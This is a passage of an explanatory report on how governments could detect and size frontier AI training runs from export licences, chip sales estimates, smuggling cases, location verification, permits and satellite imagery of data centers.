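# What Chips, Data Centers and Power Grids Reveal About Frontier AI Training

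## What the observer wants to know

Frontier models are the most capable AI models. A few companies build them, in data centers that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and can draw as much electricity as a city. Work on this scale leaves records outside the company. A chip maker records the sale, an export office may have to license it, a county approves the building, and a utility upgrades its lines and meters the power. Governments already hold some of these records and can obtain many of the others.

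An official may have to judge from chips, data centers and power grids whether a frontier training run is under way. A training run uses many chips in one continuous effort to produce or improve a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does. The official cannot log in to the developer's systems or read its code, and has no particular reason to trust what the developer reports. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the hardest version of this task, in which an agreement limits large training runs and an outside verifier must notice a run that the operator of the computers is trying to hide. In a milder version, nobody is hiding anything, and a regulator only wants to know whether a company has started a run it should have reported.

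Developers could publish what they are doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". In it, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposes to report how it allocates its computing, among other things, and plans to let outside evaluators check the figures. This would help the official follow Anthropic, but not developers that publish no figures. Even with a cooperative developer, the official would want some independent evidence to compare with the published figures.

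### Training and inference

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model based on the scores. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as honest and harmless assistants. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, classes reinforcement learning as a form of "post-training", the techniques used to refine a pretrained model. Developers often apply several of these techniques in sequence, so one model may result from several runs, some much smaller than others. Inference means running a finished model to produce output, for customers or for the developer.

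All of this happens on the same kinds of chips. An Nvidia H100, which analysts commonly use as a unit of AI computing, can help pretrain a model one week and run one for customers the next. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) advertises a single cluster for training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), inference and scientific computing.

Training and inference differ in how the chips work together. In a large training run, all the chips work on the same step, then exchange results before starting the next. This cycle repeats about once a second, a rate Kimpson and colleagues call the iteration cadence. Inference has no such shared cycle, because users' requests arrive at irregular times and the serving software constantly reshuffles them. In principle, an outsider could tell the two apart by how a site's power draw rises and falls.

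Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference. The model has to produce attempts before anything can score them, and producing them is inference by any physical measure, even though it is part of a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more broadly that this line may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as developers get more capability from inference-time computation and from adapting existing models.

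### Capacity, activity and purpose

To find out whether a training run is under way at a site, an observer has to answer three questions that need different evidence: what the site could compute (capacity), how hard it is working now (activity), and what the work is for (purpose). Capacity changes slowly, as crews install racks of chips and connect power. Activity can change within minutes, and purpose can change when an engineer starts a different program on the same chips.

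An official can rule out a site that lacks capacity, because its computers are too few or too slow to complete a frontier run in a useful time, or one that lacks activity, because its chips are idle. Judging each site alone could still miss a run spread over several data centers, since the official might dismiss them all. Epoch AI's best guess in *What you need to know about AI data centers* is that companies will mostly keep each run inside one data center for the next two years. If a site has both capacity and activity, the official still has the hardest part to do.

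One example is Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built for its Grok models. SpaceX acquired xAI in January 2026 and in May leased the whole site to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) gives its size as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. In a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Musk said he was comfortable with the lease because his company "had already moved training to Colossus 2", a newer site. Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, wrote that Claude inference would start ramping up on Colossus within days, Upstox reported.

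Both before and after the change, an official outside the site could have inferred from the sales records and the size of the substation that it held over 220,000 chips. If electricity use was also high in both periods, an official who inferred a training run from a large, busy cluster could have been right while xAI was training Grok there, but would have been wrong once the chips were answering Claude subscribers. The lease doesn't rule out future training either, because Anthropic could change its announced use for the chips without moving any hardware.

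The mix of chips in a data center is a weak clue to its purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* relays an analysis by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, which counts roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 of the related H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s in the building. Such a mixture suits inference better than one very large training run, because each training step finishes only when the slowest chip does. The clue is weak because an operator could still train on the 150,000 H100s and use the rest for other work.

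Colossus 2 is harder still. Willison (2026) quotes the registration document SpaceX filed before its public share sale, in which the company states that Grok 5 "is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". In the same passage, SpaceX discloses that Anthropic rents capacity across both sites for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but does not specify how Anthropic uses it. An official who correctly detected training at Colossus 2 would still not know whose run it was or how much of the building it occupied.

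Some developers rent most of their computing, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the computing that a developer uses from the computing that it owns. Epoch AI acknowledges that, for the sites it tracks, outsiders often do not know for sure who uses a data center once it is running. The user may not be a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. Frontier developers also use their chips for several purposes. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent most of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

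### From chips to computation

To decide whether a site has enough capacity, the official needs to know how much computation a frontier training run takes. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives two ways to work out the total for a model.

One way to estimate the computation used in training is to count operations from the model's design. For a typical language model, the total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, counting repeats. Epoch AI prefers this method when the details are available because it doesn't require guessing how efficiently the chips ran. An outside official can rarely use it because developers usually keep both numbers secret.

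The other method starts from the hardware, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give it in one line:

$$C = N \times P \times u \times t$$

Here *C* is the training computation in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips, *P* is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, *u* is utilization and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on the run's own calculations. It is lower than the share of time the chips are switched on, because a chip does no calculations while it waits for data from memory or other chips. In large training runs it is typically 30 to 50%, according to Epoch AI. Peak speed depends on how many digits the chip uses for each number, so the official has to assume a number format as well as a chip model.

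Take 100,000 H100s. Engineering notes that lone17 keeps on GitHub list the chip's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second, or about 10¹⁵. At 40% utilization the cluster performs

$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 4 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP per second.}$$

To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a total that some laws use as a threshold for reporting, it needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{19}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days.}$$

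*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a cluster of this size draws about 130 megawatts, so it would stand out among most utilities' customers.

The same 100,000 chips could spend those 29 days serving customers. They would fill the same racks and could draw power around the clock without producing a new model. In the formula, *N* and *P* describe capacity, while *u* and *t* depend on activity, but none of the four indicates what the chips were used for. An official who multiplies the four numbers from outside therefore gets an upper limit on the training done at the site.

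Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, which would take 145 days at a constant 40% utilization. Utilization can also fall far below the typical range. The Mirae analysis in Tom's Hardware puts xAI's at just 11%. If all 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 were H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them 13 days at 40% utilization and 48 days at 11%.

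The official needs to know how large a run to look for. The benchmark of 10²⁶ FLOP used to mark the top of the field. The first model above it in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, released in February 2025. By late 2026, the benchmark had become easy to reach. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that its peak performance matches that many H100s. At 40% utilization, such a site would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days.

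Some developers also no longer need that much computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 29 days on only 10,000 H100s, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates give off about 10 megawatts of heat. Far more buildings could hold such a run, which makes the official's job much harder because checking for sufficient capacity rules out fewer of them.

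### The records and who holds them

The evidence is spread across several organizations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with chip makers and distributors, whose sales records for the past few years would identify the buyers. Utilities are another source, and *How to Catch a GPU* suggests checking their electricity records for a high, continuous load that barely changes between day and night.

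One record holder may have evidence about both a site's capacity and its activity. When xAI was building Colossus 1 in 2024, officials at the city-owned utility in Memphis estimated that the site would need up to a million gallons of cooling water a day and as much as 150 megawatts of power (Fortune, 2024). Those forecasts concern capacity, while the utility's later meter readings would be evidence of activity.

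An interconnection request in the table is a customer's application to connect a new load to the electricity grid. Some sites also generate their own electricity, called behind-the-meter power because it does not pass through the grid's meter. The official needs fuel or emissions records too for these sites. A synchrophasor is a time-stamped measurement of the grid, typically reported 30 or 60 times a second.

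| Record | Who holds it | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for chips | The export-control agency (in the United States, part of the Commerce Department) | Capacity |
| Chip sales and shipment records | Chip makers, distributors, customs agencies | Capacity |
| Building and air permits | Local planning offices, environmental regulators | Capacity |
| Satellite and aerial images | Commercial imaging companies, intelligence agencies | Capacity; also activity, where the image records heat |
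| Interconnection requests | Utilities, grid operators | Future capacity |
| Cloud customer records | Companies that rent out computing | Purpose, and the capacity that each customer rents |
| Electricity meter readings | Utilities | Activity |
| Fuel and emissions records for on-site generators | The site's operator, environmental regulators | Activity |
| Water use | Water utilities | Activity |
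| Synchrophasor recordings | Grid operators, transmission companies | Activity, possibly purpose |
| Fast power measurements at the data center | The site's operator, or an inspector who installs a meter | Activity and purpose |

Purpose has the fewest entries, and each has a limitation. A cloud provider knows who pays for the chips, but not necessarily what the customer runs on them. Power measurements give more direct evidence of the computing itself, since they can detect the regular cycle of a training run. But Kimpson and colleagues caution that their method detects a repeating schedule, not training itself, so another kind of computing job with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

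## Counting chips from export licences and shipment records

Companies usually buy chips weeks or months before training on them, so sales and shipping records are some of the earliest evidence of a site's capacity. The most detailed records are export licence applications and export filings, in which the exporter has to name the buyer.

### What exporters declare

A US exporter that needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The application gives the item's control classification, model number, quantity, unit price and total value. It names the purchaser, the ultimate consignee (the party abroad that receives the goods), the end user if different, and any intermediary that handles the goods on the way. It must also describe the specific end use. From an application for a large order of AI chips, an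 official could see how many chips are in the order, who is supposed to use them and for what, and could look up their peak speed.

The bureau receives all this before anything ships. It normally consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and the regulations allow 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the President. Officials elsewhere may have to ask for access, because the law keeps applications confidential. A licence usually lasts four years and allows the exporter to ship up to a stated quantity. The exporter may send the chips in batches or never send them all, so adding up a buyer's licences gives only an upper limit on the chips received under those licences.

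An export filing records an actual shipment. The exporter or its agent submits it electronically before the goods leave the country, at least two hours before departure for air freight. Customs and Border Protection and the Census Bureau receive it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can consult it. It contains the tariff code, quantity, value, destination country and ultimate consignee, plus the licence number or the reason no licence is needed. The form has no field for end use, but the filer states whether the consignee is a direct consumer, a government, a reseller or something else. Chips sent to a reseller are likely to move again.

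These filings cover only goods that leave the United States. Most leading AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and some go straight from there to a third country. US licensing can still apply to them, because the controls extend to chips made abroad with American technology. But nobody files a US export record for these shipments, so the official has to rely on the licence file or ask the other governments for their customs data.

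### Which sales need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It covers advanced computing chips, including Nvidia's H100 and its faster successors, and the servers built around them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule restored licence requirements for three lists of countries. One list contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the other two reflect national-security and missile-technology concerns.

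The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", the possibility that chips might go on to someone other than the declared buyer. In guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that a licence requirement can depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are sent.

| Buyer and destination | Terms in late November 2026 |
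|---|---|
| China or Macau, buying Nvidia's H200, its equivalents or slower controlled chips | Licence, decided case by case if the sale meets the rule's conditions |
| China or Macau, buying faster chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation | Licence, with a presumption that the bureau will refuse |
| Other countries on the three lists | Licence, with some exceptions |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence, except for companies with US headquarters or a US parent, whose suppliers must file reports |
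| A company abroad whose headquarters or parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Licence |
| Most other buyers abroad | No licence because of the destination |
| Ordinary sales inside the United States | No export licence |

A further control covers data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing to companies from the arms-embargoed countries or Macau.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for exports to China of the H200 and less advanced chips. One condition is that the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exporters still have to apply for a licence, so each legal sale of these chips should leave a file with a named end user. But an approved application doesn't mean that chips have arrived. Epoch AI found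 that Nvidia had licences to export H200s to China but had not begun shipping them by the time its financial quarter ended in January 2026.

Congress may tighten the terms again. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that lawmakers have agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defense bill. The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

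### Domestic sales

The licence files are nearly useless for counting the chips of developers in the United States. A company that buys chips for a data center in Tennessee needs no export licence and makes no export filing. American export records would therefore not show the chips at xAI's two Colossus sites in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates had the capacity of about 550,000 H100s at the end of 2025.

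This gap covers a large part of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest hyperscalers (companies that run data centers on a huge scale), owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They keep some of their chips abroad, but exports to many of those countries need no licence either. The November rule narrows the gap in the five newly added countries, because suppliers have to report sales even when the buyer is an American company exempt from licensing.

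Many of the servers in American data centers are assembled in Taiwan, Mexico and other countries, so they appear in US import records. The Census Bureau publishes import totals about five weeks after each month ends, but the tariff codes don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones. A jump in server imports from Taiwan shows that someone is buying a lot of equipment, but not who is buying it or how many AI chips it contains. The individual customs entries held by Customs and Border Protection are more useful because they name an importer and a consignee, though the importer may be a server maker that has yet to deliver to its customer.

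Estimates of chip sales can also be checked against packaging capacity. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC joins many AI processors to their memory in a packaging step called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates CoWoS output from reports of how many wafers (the discs on which factories make chips) the packaging lines can handle each month. It then calculates how many wafers the estimated chip sales would have required, assigns them to the quarter when the packaging took place, and adjusts for unsold stock. If the chips would have required more wafers than the estimated CoWoS output, either the sales estimate is too high or the packaging estimate is too low.

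Packaging data predicted production of Amazon's Trainium2 chip well. In February 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used packaging allocations to forecast that 1.1 million would be produced that year. A year later, Amazon disclosed that more than 1.4 million had "landed" in total, which fits the forecast when added to the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI assigns to 2024. Epoch AI's first estimate, which relied on satellite images and company statements about two large data centers, was 2.5 million, too high by a factor of about 1.8.

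### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing but rarely discloses how many chips it has sold. It does publish its revenue every quarter, and Epoch AI works from there. Nvidia reports "compute" revenue separately from networking equipment, and Epoch AI first removes the few percent that comes from software and cloud services. It divides the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say when they present the results. For each model, the last step is

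$$\text{chips sold} = \frac{\text{compute revenue} \times \text{the model's share}}{\text{average price per chip}}.$$

Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in its financial year to January 2025. The H100 and the closely related H200 brought in about 80% of that, or about $82 billion. Epoch AI estimates that their average price in 2024 was between $25,000 and $32,000, which gives 2.6 to 3.3 million chips. Its full quarter-by-quarter model gives about 2.7 million for calendar year 2024.

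The chip price is the least reliable figure here, because large customers negotiate their own prices and it is often unclear in reports whether a figure covers the chip alone or its share of a complete server. In one breakdown of an eight-chip H100 server, the whole machine cost 38% more than its chips. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for this.

A public statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allows a rare test of these estimates. In late 2025, he said that, leaving out China, the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and, counted the same way, 3 million Blackwells. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for the older generation and 15% too low for the newer one, perhaps because it credited some Blackwell revenue to the wrong generation. This is very good for an estimate from public accounts, although the data on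 Nvidia is also better than the data on other chip companies.

Counting Google's chips takes more steps because Google designs its own, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's AI chip revenue, about $20 billion in 2025, and takes the 65% that comes from custom processors. It attributes around $12 billion of that to Google. It then estimates the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of its parts and applying Broadcom's estimated profit margin. For TPUv7, the newest model in the data, the result is roughly $12,000. One research firm puts the price at $8,000, at which the same spending would have bought 50% more chips.

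This method has the least data in China, where Huawei makes its own AI processors and sells them to domestic customers, because no American export record covers those sales. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would make about 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and the broker Bernstein projected 700,000, but the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000. Epoch AI suspects that the official figure may include only chips made entirely within China. An official who treated it as the total supply could underestimate Huawei's output by a factor of four.

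To add up different chip models, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds at 8-bit precision, a number format common in recent training. For instance, a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In its latest published estimate, Epoch AI puts the chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The present total must be well above that, since Nvidia alone shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

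According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals for its sales estimates extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so an estimate of one million chips would have an interval of about 670,000 to 1.5 million. The first Trainium2 estimate was off by more than that, so officials should treat the intervals as the minimum uncertainty, especially for companies that disclose less than Nvidia.

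### From sales to owners

To find a developer's capacity, the official has to divide these totals among the buyers. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia's chips by starting with Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, then using analysts' estimates to divide that half among individual companies. In 2024, Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google about 8% each.

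Epoch AI then compares these shares with each company's capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment of all kinds. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, a shrinking part of its capital spending would have gone to Nvidia in 2025, during an AI building boom. Epoch AI considered this implausible and raised the share to about 13%.

A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the largest buyers pay less. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, the number of chips they receive is higher than their revenue share implies by a factor of

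$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}.$$

With *h* at one half and a discount of 5 to 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06, which is a small correction compared with the uncertainty in the shares.

Epoch AI uses different methods for other owners. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design to those companies, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. It estimates xAI's holdings from the capacity of xAI's data centers, and on that basis each of the four largest hyperscalers owned about four to seven times as much Nvidia computing power as xAI. The remaining quarter or so of Nvidia computing power is spread among dozens of smaller cloud companies and other buyers, for which Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown. A lesser-known developer could be among these buyers without being named in any of the estimates.

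CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is unusually well documented. It has disclosed how many chips it had at the end of 2023 and 2024, and it reports its power capacity every quarter. Epoch AI estimates that it had 781,000 H100-equivalents of working chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000, or about 3% either way. A cross-check that scales from the power and computing capacity of another data center gives 734,000. Epoch AI considers the two figures consistent, but the second lies outside the interval, which covers only the uncertainties included in the model. An official would be wiser to allow for an error of 10% than 3%.

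Even a complete list of owners would not tell the official who uses the chips or where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company and does not break its totals down by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Searching sales records for their names would therefore miss nearly all of their computing.

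The official can still use total sales to check whether they have missed data centers. Epoch AI compares the capacity of the sites in its database, one of the most detailed public ones, with the chips it believes are in operation. It estimates that the database covered 46% of the total in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

### From delivery to use

After a chip is sold, it must be installed in a server, and the server must be shipped and connected, before the chip can be used for training. Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and installation can take weeks or months after the finished server arrives. Epoch AI assumes one quarter between sale and deployment when it works out which chips a new data center contains.

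That assumption matters because sales are growing fast. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were in operation. The other 4 million correspond to three months of sales. If installation took longer than assumed, the operating total would be lower.

The delay varies between companies and over time. CoreWeave told investors in early 2025 that about three months passed between buying chips and earning money from them. Epoch AI estimates that the delay had shrunk to about five weeks by the end of that year, since a company spending billions on chips has a strong reason not to leave them in storage. An official who assumes a three-month delay for every company could conclude that a site is still empty when it is already running.

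In principle, the delay gives the official some warning, because a large delivery comes before the capacity it creates. Company accounts are published too late to provide most of that warning. Nvidia reports its results about a month after a quarter ends, so a chip delivered on the quarter's first day appears in the figures about four months later, when it may have been running for weeks. Sales figures also don't show a change of use like the one at Colossus 1, which required no new chips. Export filings and customs entries are available much sooner, but they don't show how chips are used after delivery either.

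### Smuggled chips and false declarations

All these counts assume that chips end up where the seller thinks they will. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in violation of US export controls. Its central estimate is that Chinese customers have legally bought Nvidia chips equivalent to 400,000 H100s since 2022, so smuggling may have supplied more computing power than legal sales did. The researchers Grunewald and Fist had earlier estimated that over 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, also with a lot of uncertainty.

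Epoch AI's range is wide because nobody can observe this trade directly. The estimate assumes that none of the chips Nvidia attributes to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI were diverted, so it only counts diversion from smaller buyers. If that assumption is wrong, the true number could be higher. Even the top of the range is only 8% of the 20 million sold worldwide, but it is a large number for an official concerned with one country. If 300,000 H100-equivalents were in one place, they would be three times the size of the cluster that could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. There is no sign that the smuggled chips are in one place, but the shipment records cannot rule it out.

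Enforcement cases give some idea of how far to trust a declared end user. In a 2026 indictment that Epoch AI cites, the US Department of Justice accused several employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, of sending Nvidia servers to China. The servers were worth at least $500 million, and perhaps as much as $2.5 billion. If they were H100 servers at the $35,000 per chip that Epoch AI finds in public price lists, the case would involve between 14,000 and 71,000 chips. A court has yet to decide the charges.

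Another case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have ended up in China. Epoch AI summarizes an allegation that Megaspeed's data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had ordered. House Democrats have asked for records of the investigation, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it.

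If the Megaspeed allegation is true, an official who trusted the paperwork would have been wrong about which country tens of thousands of chips were in. That is enough chips for a serious training run, since 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. The alleged shortfall was identified by comparing orders with the chips actually present, which can't be done from licence applications or export filings alone. These cases don't show what share of declarations is false, because investigators look hardest where they already have suspicions. I would trust a declaration from a large, closely watched buyer more than one from a new intermediary, but neither proves where the chips are today.

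### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would replace some of this trust with measurement. The best-known proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would require a mechanism to track advanced chips through facility inspections, company attestations, or location signals from the chips.

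An attestation is another declaration by the buyer, so it has the same weakness as the export forms. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but only on the day of the visit. Location signals could provide a check at any time without a site visit.

Such a check can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a code that only it could have produced. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is harder to interpret because network congestion could also have caused it. With servers in several places, the official could narrow the area further, though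 probably to a region and not a building.

The official could then check every month a declaration that is now made only once, at export. A timely reply would also show that the chip has power, which is weak evidence that it is in use but not of what it is used for. Because the bill aims to stop smuggling to China, it might add little information about chips that American developers buy and use at home.

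Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the technology is ready. When members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, they said the technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

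The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Faisal reports that the Senate was considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense bill, and that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills. The act is probably among them, because in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), Senator Jim Banks lists Tom Cotton, who introduced it in the Senate, among the colleagues whose export-control legislation is in the package. Congress still has to pass the defense bill.

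## Finding and sizing data centers from permits and satellite images

Sales records can give an official a rough count of the chips a company has bought, but rarely their location. The data centers that house the chips are easier to find. A data center with 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws about 100 megawatts (MW) and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it usually needs cooling equipment large enough to see in satellite images. In the United States, its builder also has to apply for permits, which many local governments post online.

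An official could follow the procedure in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group compiles its public database of AI data centers. Epoch AI's researchers find a site, study images and documents, and estimate its power and chips.

### Finding a site

Epoch AI learns about most sites from news reports, company announcements, social media posts and other databases. Some reports name only a county, so the researchers have to search satellite images for a large patch of freshly cleared land. They did this after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, and recognized buildings of the same design as an Amazon data center in Indiana. They find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

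A data center can look like a warehouse or factory from above, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of equipment around the building. Cooling units with fans on top sit along the walls or on the roof, and backup diesel generators sit in rows beside the building. Power lines lead to a substation, which usually looks like a grey slab covered in metal equipment in the United States but is often indoors in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

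Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres per pixel, enough to see cleared land and large roofs. Counting cooling fans requires about 30 centimetres per pixel or better. A recent image that sharp costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, and clouds can delay it. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find unknown data centers from images alone, because many of the buildings look too ordinary. An official would usually need a tip about where to look.

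An address found in a satellite image is a better search term for permit databases than the developer's name, because the project may be listed under another company. Nebraska's records list Google's Omaha data center under Westwood Solutions LLC. *IDEM grants Google data center developers permits for additional emergency generators* (Green, 2026) reports that Google's project in Fort Wayne, Indiana, belongs to Hatchworks LLC.

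### What the permits disclose

Data centers normally need an air permit because their diesel generators pollute. The permit gives the number of generators and the size of each. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Operators often install enough generators to carry a site's full load, so the generators' combined capacity can be used to estimate peak power.

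That estimate can be far too low. Development Docket (2026) reports an application for 45 generators, with a combined capacity of about 87 MW, at a campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin. The campus is part of Stargate, the $500 billion data center programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 1.3 gigawatts (GW), about 15 times the capacity of the generators. The application may cover only a first phase, or the operator may plan to back up only a small part of the load. Epoch AI finds that low backup capacity is increasingly common at the largest sites.

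A company also needs an air permit to burn gas on site. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that the developer Crusoe applied in January 2026 to build a 933 MW gas plant at its Goodnight campus in Texas, where Google is its partner. An official can infer from the application that the campus could be very large, although some of the plant's capacity may be spare.

Water permits and utility records show how much water a site may withdraw for cooling. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) use such government records to study how American data centers strain public water systems on the hottest days. They note that limited water supplies can force operators to use dry cooling, which needs more electricity. A data center with a small water allowance may therefore be small, or it may be huge but evaporate hardly any water. At least six of the seven Stargate sites in the United States will cool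 their chips with closed loops, which evaporate hardly any water.

Building permits are most useful for dates. In Texas, builders file a description of planned work and an expected completion date with the state. The filing for the second building at Stargate's Abilene site described four data halls and an office, due on December 24, 2025. Epoch AI uses that date as the start of full operation because it fits the satellite images.

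When a county offers a developer tax relief, the agreement typically names the site and its owner and states the promised investment. Epoch AI used one of these agreements for the Goodnight campus. The promised investment is a loose guide to capacity because it may not include the computers. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computers, including $12 billion for land, construction and utilities. A promise of $10 billion would correspond to about 260 MW if it includes the computers, but to about 830 MW if a tenant buys them separately.

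### From cooling equipment to power

To estimate how many chips a building can hold, an official needs to know its IT power, the electricity that the computers themselves draw. Companies often keep this figure secret, so Epoch AI estimates it from the cooling equipment. "If you want to estimate power, cooling is pretty useful," its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

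Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that an analyst can predict a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation is

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}.$$

The cooling overhead is a little more than 1, because cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total power capacity to IT power capacity. Without better information, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and 1.4 for everyone else.

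Epoch AI illustrates the method with Google's Omaha site. In an image of one building, its researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit puts the maximum water flow at 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat, so the flow corresponds to

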